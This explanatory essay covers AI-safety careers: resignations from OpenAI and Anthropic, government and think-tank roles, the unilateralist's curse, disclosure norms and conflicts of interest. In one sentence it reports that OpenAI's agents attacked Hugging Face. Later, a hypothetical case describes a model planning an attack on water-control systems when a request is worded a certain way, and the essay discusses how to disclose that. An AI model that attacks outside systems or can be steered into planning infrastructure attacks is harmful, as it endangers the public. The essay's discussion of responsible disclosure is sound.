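The three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 had no such agreement keeping them quiet. A month earlier, one of them, Tomek Korbak, had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy" that he could say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Wiblin finds OpenAI's explanations weak because the company gave each of the three a different reason in simultaneous meetings. Even if they did mishandle sensitive information, OpenAI hasn't said exactly how, so their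 former colleagues can't easily tell what is safe to say.

### What did people achieve by leaving or staying?

NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* and Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) list several of the best-known departures. The table adds two more from OpenAI, Miles Brundage's and David Robinson's.

| Date | Who left | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI governance researcher | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly |
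| May 2024 | Jan Leike, co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team | Safety came second to products |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, OpenAI policy adviser | Wanted more independence and freedom to publish |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic safety researcher | "The world is in peril" |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI researcher | Advertising plans and the risk of manipulating users |
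| 2026 | Alex Turner, Google DeepMind researcher | A deal with the Pentagon |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic researcher | Companies were "gambling with our lives" |
| October 2026 | David Robinson, lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports | A culture that left too little room for care |

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign had the clearest result, since it helped expose a practice that OpenAI then dropped. Leike continued his alignment research at Anthropic. Jade Leung, who had led governance work at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute. But after Leike and others left, OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, so the departures may have left fewer people inside to argue for safety. The team had already failed to get the computing power it was promised, which suggests that staying would not have achieved much either.

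Coxon's resignation attracted the most attention. He had worked on pretraining, the main stage of building a large model, so he also stopped doing the kind of work that 80,000 Hours worries about most. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested and pointed out that he no longer gained from raising the company's value. Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, says Coxon's announcement was viewed more than 115 million times. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that staff at several companies then began to organise, and that some urged their executives to pause. Altman told his employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Three days after the resignation, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace.

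Coxon probably hastened that essay, but other pressures were already building. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow AI development. Hubinger and Marks also made Coxon more believable by agreeing with him while still working at Anthropic. If all the worried staff had left, nobody inside could have confirmed what he said.

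Those who stayed have had some successes. Protests by OpenAI employees helped persuade Brockman to drop a $25 million political donation. After criticism of its draft bill, Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state laws, though Wiblin says the changes so far wouldn't let states halt a dangerous model. Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Much of what the public knew about the company's models came from Robinson. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thinks Robinson's report on GPT-6 Astra was full of warnings, but OpenAI still released the model.

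Employees have not stopped the companies from building more capable models, either by leaving or by staying. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new ones by the time Anthropic sold shares to the public in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarises Axios interviews with more than two dozen anonymous sources. Some employees feared that unreleased systems were already too powerful ever to release safely, and some wanted all new training to stop. The companies might have moved faster without this pressure, but no public evidence shows by how much.

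Astral Codex Ten suggests that staff would have more power if they organised. American law protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions. It doesn't protect a strike only about human extinction, but a company would be reluctant to fire dozens of researchers it couldn't replace. Staff at two companies could also both refuse to build a risky kind of model, so that neither employer gained by going ahead. Nobody has tried this at a frontier company, and Astral Codex Ten admits that its example may be only borderline legal.

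### Jobs in government

Government employees can do harm on a larger scale than AI company employees, although they don't speed up AI by selling it. 80,000 Hours points out that busy politicians often defer to experts, so even fairly junior staff can make a big difference. Their mistakes can also have large effects. For example, a few words in California's SB 53, of the kind an aide could easily write, may have kept the Hugging Face attack outside the law's reporting rules.

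How quickly government can correct such mistakes depends on the kind of decision. Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI in a day, but changing a federal law takes majorities in both chambers of Congress. An official who fears doing lasting damage might prefer to work on rules that an agency can amend, but opponents can also remove those rules more easily.

A specialist who joins the government to improve AI testing may spend most of her time on industrial policy or competition with China, because most of her colleagues have other priorities. Political appointees have more influence than career civil servants, but nearly always need ties to the president's party and leave when the government changes. 80,000 Hours warns that even past donations to one party can shut a person out of jobs with the other. It generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion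 is slow.

The charity is most cautious about the Defense Department, where it sees "significant potential for harm" and has recommended few roles. It doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that a specialist who makes a weapon more reliable may also make commanders more willing to use it. Another is that secrecy would keep outsiders from checking the work. But the military will buy AI whether or not careful people work there, and it needs people who will say when a system isn't ready.

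The case for taking a government job is stronger than the case for a company one because good applicants are harder to replace in government. Most American civil servants can't earn much more than about $200,000 a year, far less than OpenAI offered its head of preparedness, so agencies that test AI struggle to recruit experts. If a good applicant turns down a post and the agency can't fill it, the agency loses everything that person would have contributed. 80,000 Hours also thinks that carrying out a policy is often harder than devising it, and carrying it out requires people who understand the technology.

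### Think tanks, advocacy groups and outside evaluators

People who want to avoid both kinds of employer can work for organisations that try to influence them from outside. These jobs seldom speed up AI directly, but each has its own weaknesses:

| Place of work | Likeliest way to do harm | How easily people can correct a mistake | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company, most roles | Speeding up AI | Hard once rivals have copied the advance | Pay and shares |
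| AI company, safety roles | Making an unsafe product look safe | Possible before release | Pay, shares and managers |
| Government | Making a bad rule | Slow, especially for laws | Party politics |
| Think tank | Giving officials bad advice | Easy until officials act on it | Funders |
| Advocacy group | Provoking opponents or backing a weak law | Hard once positions harden | Funders and allies |
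| Outside evaluator | Wrongly reporting that a model is safe | Possible, but perhaps after release | Need for access to companies |

Advice from a think tank can also become policy that is hard to reverse, as happened when former staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology helped design the chip export controls.

Organizations outside the AI companies can still be funded by them, as the Public First network is by Anthropic, a major funder. METR takes no money from the companies but needs their permission to see unreleased models. Its staff can at least publish a finding the companies dislike without risking shares of their own. 80,000 Hours lists government testing institutes, think tanks, nonprofit evaluators and universities as good alternatives, but acknowledges that some research is easier to do inside a company.

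### Should anyone who fears a catastrophe work at an AI company?

Bengio thinks people who put safety first should leave AI companies. Others who agree with him argue that safety staff can't change a company's course for long. If a company followed their advice not to train its next model, it would lose investors and customers to a rival that went ahead, so it would soon have to ignore them. Meanwhile, their presence would reassure the public and help the company recruit. They could do equally good research at a nonprofit, and the companies could still use whatever they published.

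People who favor taking these jobs reply that someone inside the company has to put published research into practice by understanding a safety method, adapting it to a new model and arguing for the time to use it. If everyone who worried about catastrophe refused these jobs, less careful people would take them, which is why Karnofsky thinks a mass departure would do more harm than good.

It is hard to tell whether safety work at an AI company does more harm than good, because the answer can depend on very small effects. Suppose that getting advanced AI a month sooner raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and one company researcher's safety work lowers it by 0.001 points. The work does more harm than good if it also brings advanced AI forward by more than a hundredth of a month, or about seven hours. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so people rely on broader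 beliefs, such as whether current methods could ever make superintelligent AI safe. Someone who thinks they can't will see little value in the researcher's safety work.

Whether taking a job is harmful may also depend on how many other people make the same choice. If one safety researcher leaves, the company can probably hire another. If hundreds leave together, the company might slow down because it can't operate safely without them, or it might carry on with weaker safeguards. Too few have left so far to show which would happen.

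A job that directly reduces risk, such as protecting models from theft, is much easier to justify than a job in sales or model training taken in the hope of influencing the company. The hardest jobs to judge are safety research that also improves the product and policy work that also serves the company.

### Questions to ask before accepting

An applicant can't calculate the job's full effect, but can find out a good deal before signing:

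- What will I produce in the first year, and would the company still want it if it cared only about profit? If so, the work probably speeds up AI.
- How long has the post been open, and would the employer leave it empty if I said no?
- What happened to the last people in this role? Former staff who are free to speak are a better source than the hiring manager.
- Can my manager move me to other work, and could I refuse?
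- What may I publish, and what may I tell an outside evaluator or a regulator? It is better to have a lawyer read the confidentiality and share agreements before accepting than before resigning.
- How much would I lose by leaving after one year, or after three? 80,000 Hours suggests having enough savings to live on for 6 to 12 months, and advises people who are unusually sensitive to social pressure not to take these jobs at all.
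- Which friends or colleagues outside the organisation would tell me if my views had changed for bad reasons?
- In government, who could reverse a decision I helped to make, and how long would that take? Who might hold the same powers after the next election?

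## How do people in the field try to avoid doing harm?

People in any job can sometimes take a risky step without anyone else's permission. For example, a researcher can post a finding online, and a congressional aide can leak a draft bill. Several precautions in AI governance respond to a problem that arises when many well-meaning people can each take the same step alone.

### The unilateralist's curse

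*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named a problem that arises when any one member of a group can act alone. The member who most overestimates the benefits of acting is the most likely to act, so harmful actions happen too often, even if nobody is selfish. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a grazier, thought a few rabbits "could do little harm" and imported a dozen or two, and they became the country's most hated pest.

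Suppose five people independently judge an action whose true value is −1. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A person wrongly judges the action to be good if their error is above +1, which happens 16% of the time. All five decide against it 42% of the time (0.84⁵), so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%. If they voted, a majority would approve it only 3% of the time, because at least three people would have to make an error that large in the same direction.

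| People able to act | At least one acts alone | A majority approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 9 | 79% | 1% |

By the same arithmetic, a group in which any one person has a veto will block some good actions. If an action is worth +1 and all five people must agree to it, at least one of them will wrongly block it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can stop a resolution. A think tank that lets any of five reviewers stop a report has the same problem.

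People who can't consult each other can still reduce the danger by setting a higher bar for acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best bar for a world where good and bad opportunities are equally common. With four people, each should act only if they think the action is worth at least 1. An action worth −1 then goes ahead about 9% of the time instead of 50%, while one worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

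All these figures assume independent errors. If the five people make exactly the same errors, they will all be wrong together 16% of the time, and a vote won't help.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society already manages the problem in many areas. For example, a city could probably afford to start cooling the planet alone, but he finds it hard to imagine one doing so over the world's objections. He thinks the curse matters most where disasters are rare but extreme, where regulation is weak, and where a technology is new, and that all three apply to future AI.

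### Precautions for individuals

The simplest precaution is to drop any option that could do very great damage, even if its benefits look larger. 80,000 Hours recommends this because weighing a huge benefit against a huge harm requires getting the details right, and people usually don't. Apollo Research, for example, says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it will never train a model to be catastrophically dangerous, whatever it might learn by doing so. The precaution is less useful to an official whose options all carry large risks.

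People can then consult others who know the field. 80,000 Hours advises dropping a project if a significant minority of those people expect it to do significant harm, which is a stricter test than a majority vote. If two objectors out of five were enough to stop an action in the example above, only 0.3% of actions worth −1 would go ahead, but the group would also stop 18% of actions worth +1, compared with 3% under a majority vote. 80,000 Hours does not count people who merely think a project is useless, so its rule should block fewer good projects than in this example.

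In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They wanted to discuss the dangers first. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Nobody knows whether the pause prevented an accident.

Asking people for their views separately is better than asking them as a group. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), 144 students answered factual questions several times. When students saw other people's answers, their own answers converged, but the group did not become more accurate. Asking five colleagues in a meeting may therefore provide less information than asking each of them privately in writing, especially if the director speaks first.

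80,000 Hours also recommends working in a field for one to three years, under supervision, before leading a risky project. It makes exceptions for emergencies, such as the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and thinks someone running a few university events needs far less vetting than someone advocating a major change in government policy. METR trains new staff before they handle secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes individual sessions in which they practise answering awkward questions. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses and reviews what went wrong.

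Practitioners also try to choose steps they can reverse. 80,000 Hours learned this from its early publicity, which promoted "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) because the idea easily attracted press coverage. The charity later said that most people should not do this, but many still think it is the charity's main recommendation.

When a step can't be reversed, people can sometimes divide it into smaller ones. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to produce misleading text in bulk. It released larger versions over the next nine months and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Although OpenAI couldn't take back a version once it was out, it could have stopped before releasing the next. Some researchers accused it of exaggerating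 the danger to get attention, so even a cautious release can create hype.

### Deciding what to publish

Publication is usually irreversible, so organisations have written rules for it. In the early 2000s, after some people thought two studies of viruses could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice about such papers. The agreement had no legal force, but it made it harder for an author to get round a cautious editor by going to another journal.

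AI evaluators disagree about how much to share by default. Apollo gives every new project its highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to share more has to justify it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends starting from as much openness as possible. Its minimum is for evaluators to report what they measured and how, which model they used, how uncertain the results are, and any conflicts of interest.

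The two approaches may lead to similar reports when someone has time to review each one. The UK AI Security Institute explains that the Canadian approach still withholds sensitive details about weapons, cyberattack data and ways around a model's safeguards. The default matters more when staff are too busy to review findings, since an unreviewed finding stays secret at Apollo but would be published under a policy of openness. Secrecy is the safer default for a working attack method, but a worse one for evidence that a company's safety test doesn't work, because outsiders need to know that before they rely on the test.

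METR has six levels of confidentiality, from public information to secrets that only a few staff know. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers testing the model can see its answers. METR's staff also avoid confirming that they *don't* have access to a model. If outsiders knew that METR was testing a model from one of four companies, three honest denials would reveal which company it was.

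An ordinary policy group has less to keep secret, but before publishing a report it still has to consider whether the report could create an attention hazard.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

People can also decide in advance what would make them stop or leave. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a partial example. He helped start Britain's atomic bomb project because he feared Germany was building a bomb, and later joined the Manhattan Project. He left after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated how likely the United States was to use the bomb offensively. Rotblat had a clear reason for joining, so he could recognise when it no longer applied.

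OpenAI's 2018 charter includes such a condition. If a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, which makes the promise easy to avoid. Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause also shows that a company can rewrite a condition once it becomes hard to keep.

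An employee's private condition is even easier to forget. The employee is more likely to stick to it if it depends on an event other people can observe, such as the company releasing a model before its evaluators have finished, and if a friend outside the company has a copy.

### Rules about money

Organisations can refuse contracts that stop them from naming a funder, such as Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI for the FrontierMath math test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI owns 300 of the test's questions and has the solutions to all but 50. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored just over 25% on the test, while earlier models had scored below 2%, so readers had good reason to want to know who paid for the questions.

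Disclosing a conflict of interest to readers doesn't remove it, so some organisations also limit whose money they take. GovAI, a research institute, describes its limits in *Conflict of interest*, and Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, describes its own in *Transparency and Governance*.

| Organisation | Money from companies | Protection against conflicts |
|---|---|---|
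| METR | None from AI companies, but it uses a lot of free access to their models | It refuses donations from frontier company employees and discloses conflicts it can't remove |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees for its work, but no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates | Its fee never depends on the result, and staff with a financial interest in a company don't evaluate it |
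| GovAI | No donations from for-profit organisations | People with strong conflicts keep their opinions out of the decision |
| Partnership on AI | Corporate donations, but its main corporate funding can't be tied to a project | No single partner can dictate its decisions |

Apollo's rules prevent a company from paying for a particular result, but the company can still decide not to hire Apollo again. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that small evaluators are especially vulnerable to this dependence. Refusing company money makes it harder to recruit researchers, though. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes’s Quick takes* that METR has to compete with the AI companies for them.

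Funders have conflicts of interest too. Open Philanthropy forbids its staff to trade shares in companies on a restricted list. But none of these rules prevents many groups from depending on the same donor. GovAI, for example, reports that most of its money has come from Open Philanthropy. When groups share a donor, they can all repeat that donor's mistakes, even if each is honest about its funding.

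Internal review has a similar weakness when the reviewers think alike. Armstrong describes how scientists who altered flu viruses to study them answered critics by citing internal reviews and reviews by researchers with similar priorities. Those methods had developed to catch ordinary research problems, and he saw no reason to expect them to handle a small chance of a pandemic. An AI governance group could reduce the problem by paying an outside critic to review its riskiest reports, as long as the critic doesn't depend on the group for most of their income.

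### Writing laws that people can correct

Collingridge's dilemma means that legislators may have to regulate AI before they understand its dangers, so they need ways to fix their mistakes. One way is to give a law an expiry date. In the Patriot Act of 2001, Congress gave the government new surveillance powers but set 16 of the provisions to expire at the end of 2005. This forced Congress to vote again, and in 2006 it made 14 of the 16 permanent.

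An expiry date can also end a useful law by accident. A 2015 law protects American companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks. It lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 while Congress was deadlocked over the budget. Expiry dates therefore suit new government powers, which Karnofsky fears later officeholders could abuse, better than they suit safety duties that companies might wait out.

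Legislators can also let another body adjust a law's thresholds. The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object, whereas California's legislature has to pass any change to SB 53's definitions. The Commission can correct an outdated threshold faster than a legislature can, but companies can concentrate their lobbying on that one institution.

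Legislators can protect small firms by exempting them, as SB 53 does from its main duties, or by keeping the duty and reducing the penalty, as the EU's AI Act does. A large company that breaks the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. For a small or medium-sized firm, the limit is whichever is lower. A start-up with €10 million in revenue therefore risks at most €300,000, but it still has to pay for compliance.

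Independent audits are meant to catch what companies miss or hide, but legislators have to make sure the audits happen. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor check it for bias and to publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and found published audits from only 18. The law leaves employers a lot of room to decide whether their software is covered, so the researchers couldn't tell how many had broken it. Illinois's audit requirement for AI developers should be easier to enforce, because it applies to a few very large companies that regulators can identify.

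### A report, a briefing or silence?

Suppose a policy analyst at a think tank discovers that a popular AI model will plan a working attack on the computers that control a city's water supply if the user words the request in a certain way. She could publish a report, privately brief officials and the company behind the model, or say nothing.

She first rules out publishing the exact wording, because anyone could copy it. She also rules out staying silent forever, because criminals might discover the weakness themselves.

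Then she asks three people for written opinions before they hear from one another. One is a security specialist who can check the finding, another is a water engineer who knows whether the attack would work, and the third is a colleague who usually favours publishing. Telling twenty people would give her more opinions but make a leak more likely. She also considers whether other teams have found the same weakness and kept quiet. If they have, they may know of a danger in publishing that she has missed.

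A practitioner who has never handled a potentially harmful discovery asks for help from someone who has. Computer security researchers often tell a product's maker about a flaw before publishing it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally waits 45 days before publishing, and Google's Project Zero gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw.

A private briefing keeps more options open, because she can still publish next month but can't take back a report once people have downloaded it. She should refuse any confidentiality agreement that would stop her from publishing. She writes down the date she will publish if the company hasn't fixed the problem, and gives a copy to her director.

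An example with invented numbers shows how much that date matters. Suppose criminals have a 1% chance each week of finding and using the weakness. A public report raises this to 3% but forces the company to fix the problem in two weeks. After a private briefing, the company has an 80% chance of fixing it in six weeks, and otherwise does nothing until she publishes. The table gives the chance of an attack within a year, and its final column shows the result if a report raises the weekly chance to 10% instead.

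| Choice | Report raises the weekly chance to 3% | Report raises it to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 41% | 41% |
| Private briefing with no deadline | 13% | 13% |
| Private briefing, then a report after 13 weeks if needed | 8% | 10% |
| Immediate report | 6% | 19% |

Silence is by far the worst choice in both columns. An immediate report is slightly better than a briefing if it gives criminals little help, and much worse if it gives them a lot. Since she can't be sure how much it would help them, the briefing with a deadline is a sensible choice. If the company has let people download the model, it can't fix the copies they already have, so she should concentrate on warning the water companies instead.

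When she publishes, she can say what the model can do, how she tested it and how confident she is, without giving the wording. California's SB 53 offers her limited help. It lets members of the public report serious AI incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but a dangerous ability that nobody has used may not count as an incident. Its whistleblower protections cover certain employees of AI companies, so they wouldn't protect an analyst at a think tank.

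### Has anyone tested these precautions?

No published study seems to compare AI governance projects that used these precautions with similar projects that didn't. Bostrom and colleagues' figures come from a mathematical model. METR and Apollo describe their rules but don't report how many leaks or bad decisions the rules have prevented.

Related tools have the same gap. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) found that few resources for evaluating AI systems offer evidence that they work in practice. Carvão and colleagues built a tool that scores AI bills on how strongly they emphasise goals such as safety, security and competition, but they deliberately don't assess whether a bill would work.

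Evidence from outside AI on disclosing conflicts of interest is mixed. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser, and some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the people they advised didn't make enough allowance for it. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that disclosure helped when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, because having to disclose it led many to avoid it. These experiments favour rules like METR's refusal of company money over disclosure alone, though estimating the value of coins is very different from evaluating AI safety.

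The field could test some precautions directly. A funder could send a random half of its policy reports to an outside critic before publication, then ask experts who didn't know which reports the critic had seen to look for serious errors in all of them. Testing whether a precaution prevents rare disasters would be much harder, because the field might go decades without one.

### The cost of too much caution

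Bostrom and colleagues raise a case that challenges their own advice. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought he shouldn't leak them, so a vote among those people would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote could include outsiders, but whoever chooses the voters can often determine the result.

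The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people already have plenty of reasons to conform, including loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of thinking of anything better. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, similarly suggests that people may already conform about as much as the curse requires, so a deliberate rule to conform would make them too cautious. Whether that applies to AI governance probably depends on the workplace, since a civil servant who needs six signatures to act has less use for the rule than a researcher with a large online following.

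Deference can also produce groupthink. If most people in a field get their opinions from the same few experts, a majority vote mainly counts those experts' followers. A reader of the essay proposed a good compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." 80,000 Hours makes a similar distinction between someone's own impression and their view after considering other people's opinions. People can argue openly for an unpopular view while using the combined view to decide on risky actions. This works only if arguing openly doesn't reveal dangerous information.

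The story of Ignaz Semmelweis supports both defying a consensus and keeping good relations with the people who hold it. In 1847 he realised that doctors could save patients by cleaning their hands, but his hospital later demoted him and abandoned the practice. The essay lists him among people who did great good by acting alone. But he also needed other doctors to wash their hands. 80,000 Hours blames part of the failure on miscommunication and political conflict, and thinks better relations with his colleagues could have saved thousands of lives.

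Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to trust an organisation, because they can't tell whether it is withholding evidence or has none. METR tells its staff to avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company has a model able to do a certain task, except in official communications. This protects confidential information, but it also limits what the best-informed people can say. An organisation can regain some trust by letting an independent expert examine the full evidence and publicly confirm that it supports the conclusion.

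Caution can also lead to deaths. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects. Stopping the research would make little sense, because later trials are meant to catch side effects, and people are dying of malaria in the meantime. Similarly, a policy analyst can take more risks with a draft that ten critics will read than with a press release.

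80,000 Hours expects cautious people, who need its warnings least, to take them most seriously. Suppose three careful people and two careless ones could each take the action worth −1. The careless people's errors have a standard deviation of 1, as before, and the careful people's have a standard deviation of 0.5, so each careful person wrongly approves the action 2% of the time. There is a 34% chance that at least one of the five people takes the action. If the three careful people read about the unilateralist's curse and decide never to act alone, the chance falls only to 29%, and the field loses whatever good those three would have done by acting alone.
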